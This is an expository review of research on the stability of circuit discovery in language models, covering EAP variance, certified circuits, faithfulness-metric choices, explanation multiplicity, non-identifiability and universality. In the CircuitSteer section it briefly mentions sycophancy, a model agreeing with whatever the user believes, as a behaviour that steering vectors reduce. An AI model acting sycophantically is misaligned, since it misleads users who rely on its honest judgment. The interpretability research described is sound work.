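Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) write in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. But EAP treats $M$ as a straight line between $a'$ and $a$, so it is inaccurate where $M$ curves. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients do for images.

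### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a phrase like "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. This variation is real rather than measurement error, since an edge can matter more for some sentences than for others. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of noise to the real variation.

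They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on changed data. The first test used bootstrap resamples, which draw $n$ inputs at random with replacement from the original $n$, so some inputs occur several times and others not at all. The second used newly generated datasets, and the third used paraphrased prompts. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions. The third task was subject-verb agreement. The entries are mean Jaccard indices between pairs of circuits.

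| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
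| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits have 30 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 22 edges, and an index of 0.790 means they share 26 or 27.

GPT-2 small's agreement circuit has only one edge, so its perfect score means little. The paraphrase average excludes agreement, and without it the bootstrap average over the five remaining combinations is only 0.43. Circuit size also affects the scores. Llama's IOI circuits have only seven edges under a typical configuration, while GPT-2 small's has 20. Swapping one edge lowers the index to 0.75 in a circuit of seven, but only to 0.90 in a circuit of 20. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are much harder to find in more capable models, but part of the drop may come from the size of the circuits.

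Circuits with different edges can also perform alike. For Llama on Greater-Than, the bootstrap circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 21% of inputs, and this figure varied by only about two percentage points between resamples. Many of the edges that differ between resamples must therefore have little effect on the output. The agreement circuits from the same model overlapped more, but their answers differed from the full model's 80% of the time, so relatively stable circuits can still be bad explanations.

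In a plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the researchers write that two people studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions. This overstates the effect of resampling, since most resampled circuits share a substantial part of their edges. It is more accurate for analysis settings, since some changes to them produced circuits with almost no edges in common.

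Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this standard. A single threshold also ignores circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a network's edges would have an index of about 0.82. The proposal is useful as a reporting practice if researchers also report circuit size.

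### How often two edges swap places

Suppose that two edges have true mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09 and that the cut-off falls between them. A researcher averages over $n$ inputs, and the errors in the two averages are independent. If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the weaker edge comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.10 - 0.09}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/n}}\right)$$

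where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of each score | Inputs | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 100 | 7% |
| Equal to the mean | 100 | 23% |
| Equal to the mean | 400 | 7% |
| Equal to the mean | 1,000 | 1% |

Using EAP instead of exact effects can thus triple the error rate at the same sample size, and a researcher needs four times as many inputs to make up for it. Two teams that each draw their own 100 inputs and use EAP would disagree about the order 35% of the time.

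More data solves this case, but it helps much less when two edges have nearly equal means. If the true means are 0.100 and 0.099 and the standard deviations equal the means, ranking the edges on 1,000 inputs still gives the wrong order 41% of the time. With thousands of edges to rank, some will often be nearly tied at the cut-off. Confusing two such edges hardly matters for a claim about how well the circuit works, but it matters if somebody publishes the list of edges as the mechanism.

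### Why the bootstrap looks worse than fresh data

Resampling the same inputs disturbs a circuit more than drawing new ones. This is odd because the variance of an average is $\sigma^2/n$ between fresh samples and about the same between bootstrap resamples of one sample, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap when they can't collect more data.

Méloux and colleagues say the gap arises because the bootstrap mimics the effect of a limited sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. But fresh datasets are limited samples too, so the tests probably also differed in some other way. For Llama on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and on 15% in the fresh-data test, and resampling alone shouldn't make the typical circuit so much worse. The IOI sentences came from two sources, an existing dataset and a generator,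 and perhaps the bootstrap used one and the fresh datasets the other. A gap would also appear if the fresh datasets were larger. Either way, the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence that circuits are more robust to new prompts than to resampling.

### The counterfactual is part of the question

Some instability would remain with unlimited data. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues created the corrupted input by adding random noise to a token's embedding, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

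Increasing the amplitude of a disturbance changes what the researcher is estimating. Slight and severe disturbances may act through different edges, so two different circuits can both be right, each for its own amplitude. Méloux and colleagues recommend trying a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes.

They also distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit even unlimited evidence. Unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because better estimators or more inputs might remove some of the variation.

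### A less noisy score

The noise that comes from the approximation is the easiest part to attack. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Both methods move the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ equal steps. At step $k$ the edge has activation $a^k$ and the metric has gradient $g^k$ with respect to it. For a single number in the activation, the scores are

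$$\text{EAP-IG} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG thus assumes that the activation moves equally far in every step, whereas CEAP uses the distance it actually moves. Wu and colleagues give an example in which this matters. A function is the sum of two branches, and the input moves from 0 to 3. In the first branch, the activation moves most in the middle stretch, where it has no effect on the output:

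| Input moves from | Activation moves by | Gradient | CEAP adds | EAP-IG adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Total | 5/3 | | 2/3 | 10/9 |

The branch really changes the output by 2/3, which is its CEAP score. The second branch changes the output by 1 and scores 1 under both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important branch first. (The paper prints EAP-IG scores three times as large for both branches, which leaves the order the same.)

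Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance avoids this mistake and gives the larger score to the branch that changes the output more when patched. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it nonlinearly, so the theorem does not guarantee the right order in a whole transformer. The theorem also covers one pair of inputs, not variation between samples, and scores can be consistent across samples but still wrong. The claim that CEAP reduces resampling variance rests on experiments.

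For these, they drew four subsets of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 for each of the same three tasks, and compared the resulting circuits. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, and neither method was consistently better. CEAP modestly improves stability with similar compute, but it does not reduce the variation in the exact effects.

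### Different sentences, different circuits

Some of that variation has a pattern. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and compared them. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one test, they ran a sentence through the circuit found for a sentence with a different template. The full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect one, while this circuit gave it a probability 0.22 lower.

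An average over several templates can therefore be precise but misleading. If an edge has an effect of 0.20 on half the sentences and none on the rest, its mean effect is 0.10 and the standard deviation is also 0.10, even without noise. Sampling more sentences from the same mixture makes the estimate of this mean more precise, although the edge doesn't have an effect of 0.10 on any sentence. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case in which an SAE feature looked important for IOI as a whole but was involved only in sentences where the repeated name comes first.

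This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrase. However, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can stay similar even when the circuits for single sentences differ. They also did not test paraphrases for subject-verb agreement.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in countless ways. Training models to have few nonzero weights did not make circuits more alike across templates. In a coding task, the circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 to 0.34 in models with sparse weights, and about 0.37 in ordinary ones. Still, the agreement templates fell into only two groups, and a few circuits may cover a lot of ordinary usage. Low overlap between edges also doesn't rule out that the circuits carry out the same algorithm.

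### Bad scores on single inputs

A circuit that is faithful on average can look terrible on individual inputs. Wu and colleagues call this sample-wise variance and consider it largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean input. If the model's change is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.40, $U$ is 0.2. If they are 0.005 and 0.105, the gap is again 0.10, but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values do come mostly from inputs on which the model itself barely responds, and that the plain gap tends to be smaller on those inputs. They recommend adding up the changes over all inputs before taking the ratio, which keeps a few tiny denominators from dominating the result.

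This account of why a circuit's scores vary is convincing, but Méloux and colleagues found variation in the effects of the edges, which still moves edges across the cut-off. The two kinds of variation are related, because edge scores tend to rise together when the model responds more strongly to an input. The errors in their averages are therefore not independent. If the scores of the two edges in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a swap would fall from 23% to 15%. Wu and colleagues also find that important edges rise more than minor ones, so this benefit will differ from edge to edge.

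### Leaving out the borderline cases

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that some components will be too close to call and leave them out. Their procedure can use any circuit-finding method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit from the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
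4. Certify a component as "in" if its inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if its exclusion rate is. Abstain on the rest.

The certificate concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If two datasets differ by $r$ edits, the random deletion removes every difference with probability at least $p^r$, and the remaining examples are then the same. An inclusion rate can therefore differ between the datasets by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half for any number of edits up to

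$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Within this radius, Anani and colleagues' certificate rules out a component switching from "in" to "out" or from "out" to "in". They also state that, with 99.9% confidence, the certified circuit does not change at all, but their proof does not establish this. For images they use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives a radius of one edit. That edit could lower a component's inclusion rate from just over 0.95 to about 0.55. The component would still be in most of the circuits, but it would fall below the threshold, and a new run would abstain on it.

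The certificate holds for any edits within the radius, including the worst ones, a guarantee that no bootstrap can provide. However, a radius of one is small for a dataset of 50 images, because a colleague's 50 newly collected images may differ from the original set by 50 edits. The certificate also applies only to the same network and analysis settings.

In the language experiments, the radii of up to 59 edits on 100 prompts depend on a deletion rate of 0.99. At that rate, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. If the empty runs count against an edge, it can't reach an inclusion rate of 0.85, the lowest threshold in these experiments. The large radii thus depend on how the code handles an empty dataset.

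Abstaining makes circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answers every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the edges (still more than 4,000), compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits outperform a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, which suggests that leaving out undecided components improves results beyond what averaging achieves.

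The most striking accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 classifies 7% correctly and the certified circuits classify 94% correctly. But Anani and colleagues test the circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. Also, a circuit that correctly classifies pictures the full network gets wrong does not faithfully describe what the network does with those pictures, even if the circuit is stable.

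## Analysts' choices and rival circuits

Two people can study the same network on the same sentences and publish different circuits. Each has to decide how to switch off everything outside the circuit, how to score the circuit that remains, and how many edges it can have. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, and choosing a different one can change the result substantially.

### What a faithfulness score measures

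The figure of 87% for the faithfulness of the IOI circuit comes from one particular way of running the circuit alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- the units of the circuit, such as layers, heads, neurons or SAE features;
- whether to ablate whole components (nodes) or single edges;
- the replacement value, which can be zero, noise, an average, or the value on another input (resample ablation);
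- whether to ablate at every token position or only at certain ones;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit again under other settings. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at specific positions. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favours the wrong name. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

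A circuit's faithfulness score depends even on whether researchers average before or after taking ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit is 100% faithful. But taking the ratio for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

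Some of these choices have a right answer. If the claim is about edges, the test should ablate edges. The right replacement value is harder to determine. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so its program is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods that use resample ablation, but graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues applied all three to edges and graded them against the resample-ablation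 circuit, the methods made no mistakes.

The same applies to indirect object identification (IOI). Zero ablation is a test for both the components that decide a name should come next and those that pick the name. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences leaves the first group working, so it tests only for the second. Circuits found by these two methods can differ and both be correct, as long as neither team presents its circuit as the only one for the task.

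### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much such choices matter when they all vary together, using GPT-2 small on IOI and an analysis plan registered before the main run. The motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that includes the system's general logic. A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would file an incompatible one.

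The study crosses seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that the circuit search optimises | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted input | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold on that metric | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the sentences | 5 |

Five of the ablation methods use corrupted inputs and two do not, so there are 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Multiplying these by the objectives, prompts and seeds gives 1,540 searches. Each search has 12 combinations of metric and threshold, which makes 18,480 analyses. Searches with one of the seven objectives always crashed because of an error in the software library, which Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale did not repair the error because the library was part of what the study was testing,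 so 15,840 analyses remained. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 edges.

A fixed program then translated every circuit into a short claim of the kind a provider might file. The main version states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Nine different claims came out:

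| Claim | Share $p_c$ | $p_c^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late layers, sparse | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late layers, moderate | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late layers, distributed | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early layers, sparse | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle layers, moderate | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| Middle layers, distributed | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
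| Early layers, moderate | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

If two analysts each pick an analysis at random, they both arrive at claim $c$ with probability $p_c^2$. The chance that their claims differ, which Mahale calls the flip rate, is therefore

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 1 - 0.2685 = 0.7315$$

The published flip rate is 73.2% because the exact formula excludes pairs in which both analysts pick the same analysis. With nine claims, the flip rate could not exceed $1 - 1/9$, or 88.9%. In 23% of all pairs, one analyst reaches the claim "early layers, distributed" and the other reaches "late layers, sparse".

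Agreeing on one setting in advance doesn't help much. If all analysts use the same metric, the flip rate falls to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other six choices leaves it between 70% and 73%. The seed has the smallest effect, so for claims this broad, the sample of sentences seems to matter much less than the settings. The 59.4% mostly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much worse the model does without the selected parts. It accounts for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric, because almost every analysis that used it produced a circuit.

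### Circuits of ten edges and of ten thousand

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges, but this mostly reflects differences in circuit size. The Jaccard index of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.001, even if the large circuit contains the small one. According to the published counts, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other in 47% of pairs, so these pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4% whatever their edges were.

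Size also affects the claims. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's total, produce the same claim, which the counts imply is "early layers, distributed". Mahale considers this a contradiction of "late layers, sparse". The two do conflict as statements in a filing, but they can both be true of the network. In Wang and colleagues' account, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other one. A very small circuit could contain only the last steps, while a very large one could also include the early steps.

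To address this problem, Mahale calculates the flip rate separately for each size. The study also includes circuits made of randomly chosen edges for comparison.

| Edges in each circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
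| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Across all pairs of equal size, the flip rate is 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the discovered circuits carry information. Their advantage comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 edges. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component, so they always yield the same claim and are useless for comparison. When Mahale also removes size from the claim, leaving only "early", "middle" or "late", the flip rate is 27.1%.

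That last number is the most defensible of the headline figures, but it averages over two different groups. Claims never differ between circuits with at least 5,000 edges, which make up about 40% of the equal-size pairs. Among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the ones small enough to be of much use as explanations, claims with the size term still differ in about 45% of equal-size pairs.

Other features of the design limit what the numbers mean. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the analyses, including 78% of those using sufficiency, which normally measures how well the selected parts do alone, but only 0.3% of those using comprehensiveness. The program that turns circuits into claims is also open to dispute. Changing its size categories moves the flip rate between 70% and 77%, and dropping size from the claim without holding it fixed lowers it to 57%. The study has one author and covers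 one model and one task. It shows that a claim about where GPT-2 small performs IOI can depend heavily on the analysis, but the flip rate of 73.2% is for this set of options and this way of wording claims.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

Better methods would remove disagreement caused by noise, but not disagreement caused by non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations satisfy all the criteria. Non-identifiability is hard to establish in a language model because nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

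Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this with simple logic gates:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

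$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The two formulas always give the same answer but pass through different intermediate values, so they make different claims about what happens inside.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each one, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that the labels agree with the activations throughout, finding an average of 536 per circuit. The same neuron can fit more than one label. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the dividing line between "off" and "on" is at 0.25, and AND if it is at 0.75. The right label depends on how later neurons use the value, and often several labellings of the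 whole circuit work.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement them. They tested each placement with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher sets an intermediate value of the algorithm to what it would be on another input, does the same to the neurons that supposedly hold it, and checks that the algorithm and the network give the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements.

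The ambiguity was greater in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

The raw counts overstate the variety of explanations. Adding an irrelevant connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 are presumably near-copies. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, which is too few to rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates increased, up to four. A language model uses the same weights for many more tasks, which may constrain the explanations further.

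Their evidence from a bigger network doesn't settle this. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final part, but they had designed that part as a stack of three-neuron layers so they could search it. The toy networks do show that perfect scores on the usual tests don't imply a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters to somebody who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, though Méloux and colleagues add that it may not matter to somebody who only wants to predict or control the network.

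### Different edges, one mechanism?

Rival circuits might be less of a problem if they are the same mechanism with some inessential edges swapped. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that they are, using a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again, and must then predict the target. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into bands by word frequency and built a dataset from each of four bands, plus a control dataset that samples words by frequency. Using three samples per dataset in each of five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

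Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The circuits it found for different bands overlapped only slightly less than those it found for different samples from the same band. Average edge overlap was 0.76 between bands and 0.79 within a band in the smallest model, and 0.37 and 0.39 in the largest. Edges that seemed specific to one band also helped on every other band. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all five datasets raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the models, the gain on the other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

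Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation and think it arises because the model has redundant pathways. If either of two edges is sufficient, a search that deletes edges in turn can remove whichever matters slightly less on its sample, which makes the other indispensable. In support of this, only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three samples from their band. Edges found in at least three of the five datasets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly common edges had missed, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

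To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules had an edge overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

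This control is useful, but it covers the easier case, in which the two rules give different answers and a circuit for one should fail on the other. Two mechanisms that reach the *same* answers by different steps would both pass a transfer test, as both XOR formulas would. The paper's interchange interventions have a similar weakness. Swapping activations between bands worked almost perfectly, but in the 410-million-parameter model it worked best at layer 23 of 24, where the residual stream presumably already holds the answer. A swap there would then succeed however the model had reached that answer.

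The contents of the circuits are better evidence for a single mechanism on this task. A familiar explanation of this kind of copying is that some heads record the previous token, and induction heads use that record to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Between 85% and 100% of this machinery is common to all the datasets. The edges that vary belong disproportionately to heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. Ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so the rest of the model did not contain a complete backup mechanism.

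A smaller repetition on subject-verb agreement showed the same split between edges and performance. It did not reproduce two other patterns from the copying task, where circuits for rare words were larger and transferred better to common words than common-word circuits did to rare words.

Whether an analyst notices such differences depends on whether they describe the circuit by its components or by its edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing edges of every component in the largest model's common core, instead of only the edges the search had selected, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. An analyst who reports components would therefore consider the core nearly complete, even though most of the performance is missing when only the selected edges are kept.

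### The reply from individual examples

If the circuits in Mahale's study were also one mechanism in different forms, the flip rate would only measure which version the search happened to return. Mahale replies that equivalent circuits should get the same examples right. Pairs of circuits did agree on 60.3% of examples, but some of that is inevitable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

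Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracies alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The reported value is 0.015, which corresponds to an expected agreement of about 59.7%. At that value, knowing whether one circuit got a sentence right barely helps predict whether another did.

This is a fair test of whether the circuits in the pool are interchangeable, and it shows that they aren't. It is weaker evidence that the model contains rival mechanisms, because many of these circuits barely do the task. A third of them have ten edges, and the smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time, roughly the accuracy of guessing at random between the two names. Two independent sets of random guesses would also have a kappa of about zero. By contrast, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared recovered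 at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

Kappa is also hard to interpret at the other end, where accuracy reaches 95%. If one circuit is right on every sentence and another on 95% of them, they agree 95% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is zero. The reply is strongest for circuits of intermediate size, which make enough mistakes to compare and also have a kappa below 0.05.

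Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits on individual examples. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. This does little to answer Mahale, because circuits that make unrelated mistakes would agree about as often. Accuracies among these models ranged from about 88% to 96%, and two such circuits would agree on 79% of examples at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher. By Mahale's measure, the circuits in these models might therefore also be close to unrelated. Even if they were, the argument for a single mechanism could still rest on the common core.

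### Steering vectors from unstable circuits

Differences between circuits can also disappear when researchers use the circuits. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) links SAE features in successive layers that are active together and have similar directions, then keeps the links that are more frequent on, say, toxic text than on harmless text. It averages the directions of the linked features in each layer into a steering vector, and adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream to make the model less toxic.

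Saadatinia and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma-2-2B with two random samples of prompts. The edges of the two resulting circuits overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The steering vectors were more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and they changed the model's behaviour by almost the same amount. The researchers attribute this to the averaging, which is insensitive to exactly which edges the circuit contains.

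Some of the similarity between the vectors comes simply from the features they share. If two vectors average equally many features and all the feature directions are at right angles, their cosine is the fraction of features they share, which is $2J/(1+J)$ for a Jaccard index $J$. The Jaccard index was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy, which gives expected cosines of 0.93 and 0.77. The toxicity vectors are no more alike than this predicts. The sycophancy vectors are considerably more alike than predicted, so the features they don't share probably point in similar directions, which would mean that different features do the same job.

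The agreement is also specific to those two samples. The resampled circuits' edges overlapped with those of the circuit from the original prompt split by only 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the vectors' similarity fell to 0.83 and 0.77. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the harmless comparison text for toxicity with general web text, edge overlap fell to 0.07 and vector similarity to 0.60, though steering still worked. For sycophancy, the same replacement left no edges in common, and steering had no effect on behaviour. A stable vector is useful for steering the model, but it doesn't validate the circuit behind it. Saadatinia and colleagues describe their edges as candidate signs of causal influence rather than proof of it.

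### What would tell the readings apart

A fair comparison would use circuits that answer the same question, with the same ablation, metric and approximate size, and would exclude circuits that can't do the task. Mahale's data could probably support this comparison already. Comparing the circuits' logits instead of whether each answer was right would also help, since two accurate circuits make too few errors to compare.

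Suppose that two good circuits, A and B, still have different edges. Ablating those edges in the full model, separately and then together, would distinguish three cases:

| Ablate the edges only in A | Ablate the edges only in B | Ablate both sets | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Little harm | Little harm | The search picked up inessential edges |
| Little harm | Little harm | Serious harm | The model has two interchangeable routes |
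| Serious harm | Serious harm | Serious harm | Each circuit leaves out part of the mechanism |

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that the redundancy is in the model rather than in the search, but they did not run this experiment. Even then, other components may compensate for the ablated ones, which would make the harm look too small.

If the dispute is about the algorithm rather than the edges, it helps to run an experiment for which the two accounts predict different outcomes. For example, if the neuron that is 0, 0.5 or 1 computes AND, then 0 and 0.5 mean the same thing and swapping them should change nothing, but if it computes OR, the swap should have an effect. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they reversed the position and name signals separately. In the XOR networks, several explanations passed every interchange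 test, so choosing between them would need a stricter criterion, such as also accounting for the neurons that an explanation leaves out.

Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, with 924 circuit searches, but had not run it by August 2026. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the same model, so researchers could apply both the kappa test and the transfer test to one set of circuits.

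## Retraining the network with a new seed

The rival circuits for GPT-2 small all came from one set of weights. Retraining the model from a new seed changes the weights, and the new network may not contain the same mechanisms as the old one. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020, imagined a periodic table of features that researchers could consult for every new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers have to start from scratch with each model.

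It has a strong form and several weaker ones:

- Same part, same place: the new network has a matching neuron or head in the same layer.
- Same function: some part of the new network does the job, wherever it is.
- Same timing: the part appears at the same point in training.
- Same algorithm: the network reaches its answer by the same steps, whichever parts carry them out.

### Neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron $i$ in one model with every neuron $j$ in each of the other four. Among tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

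$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

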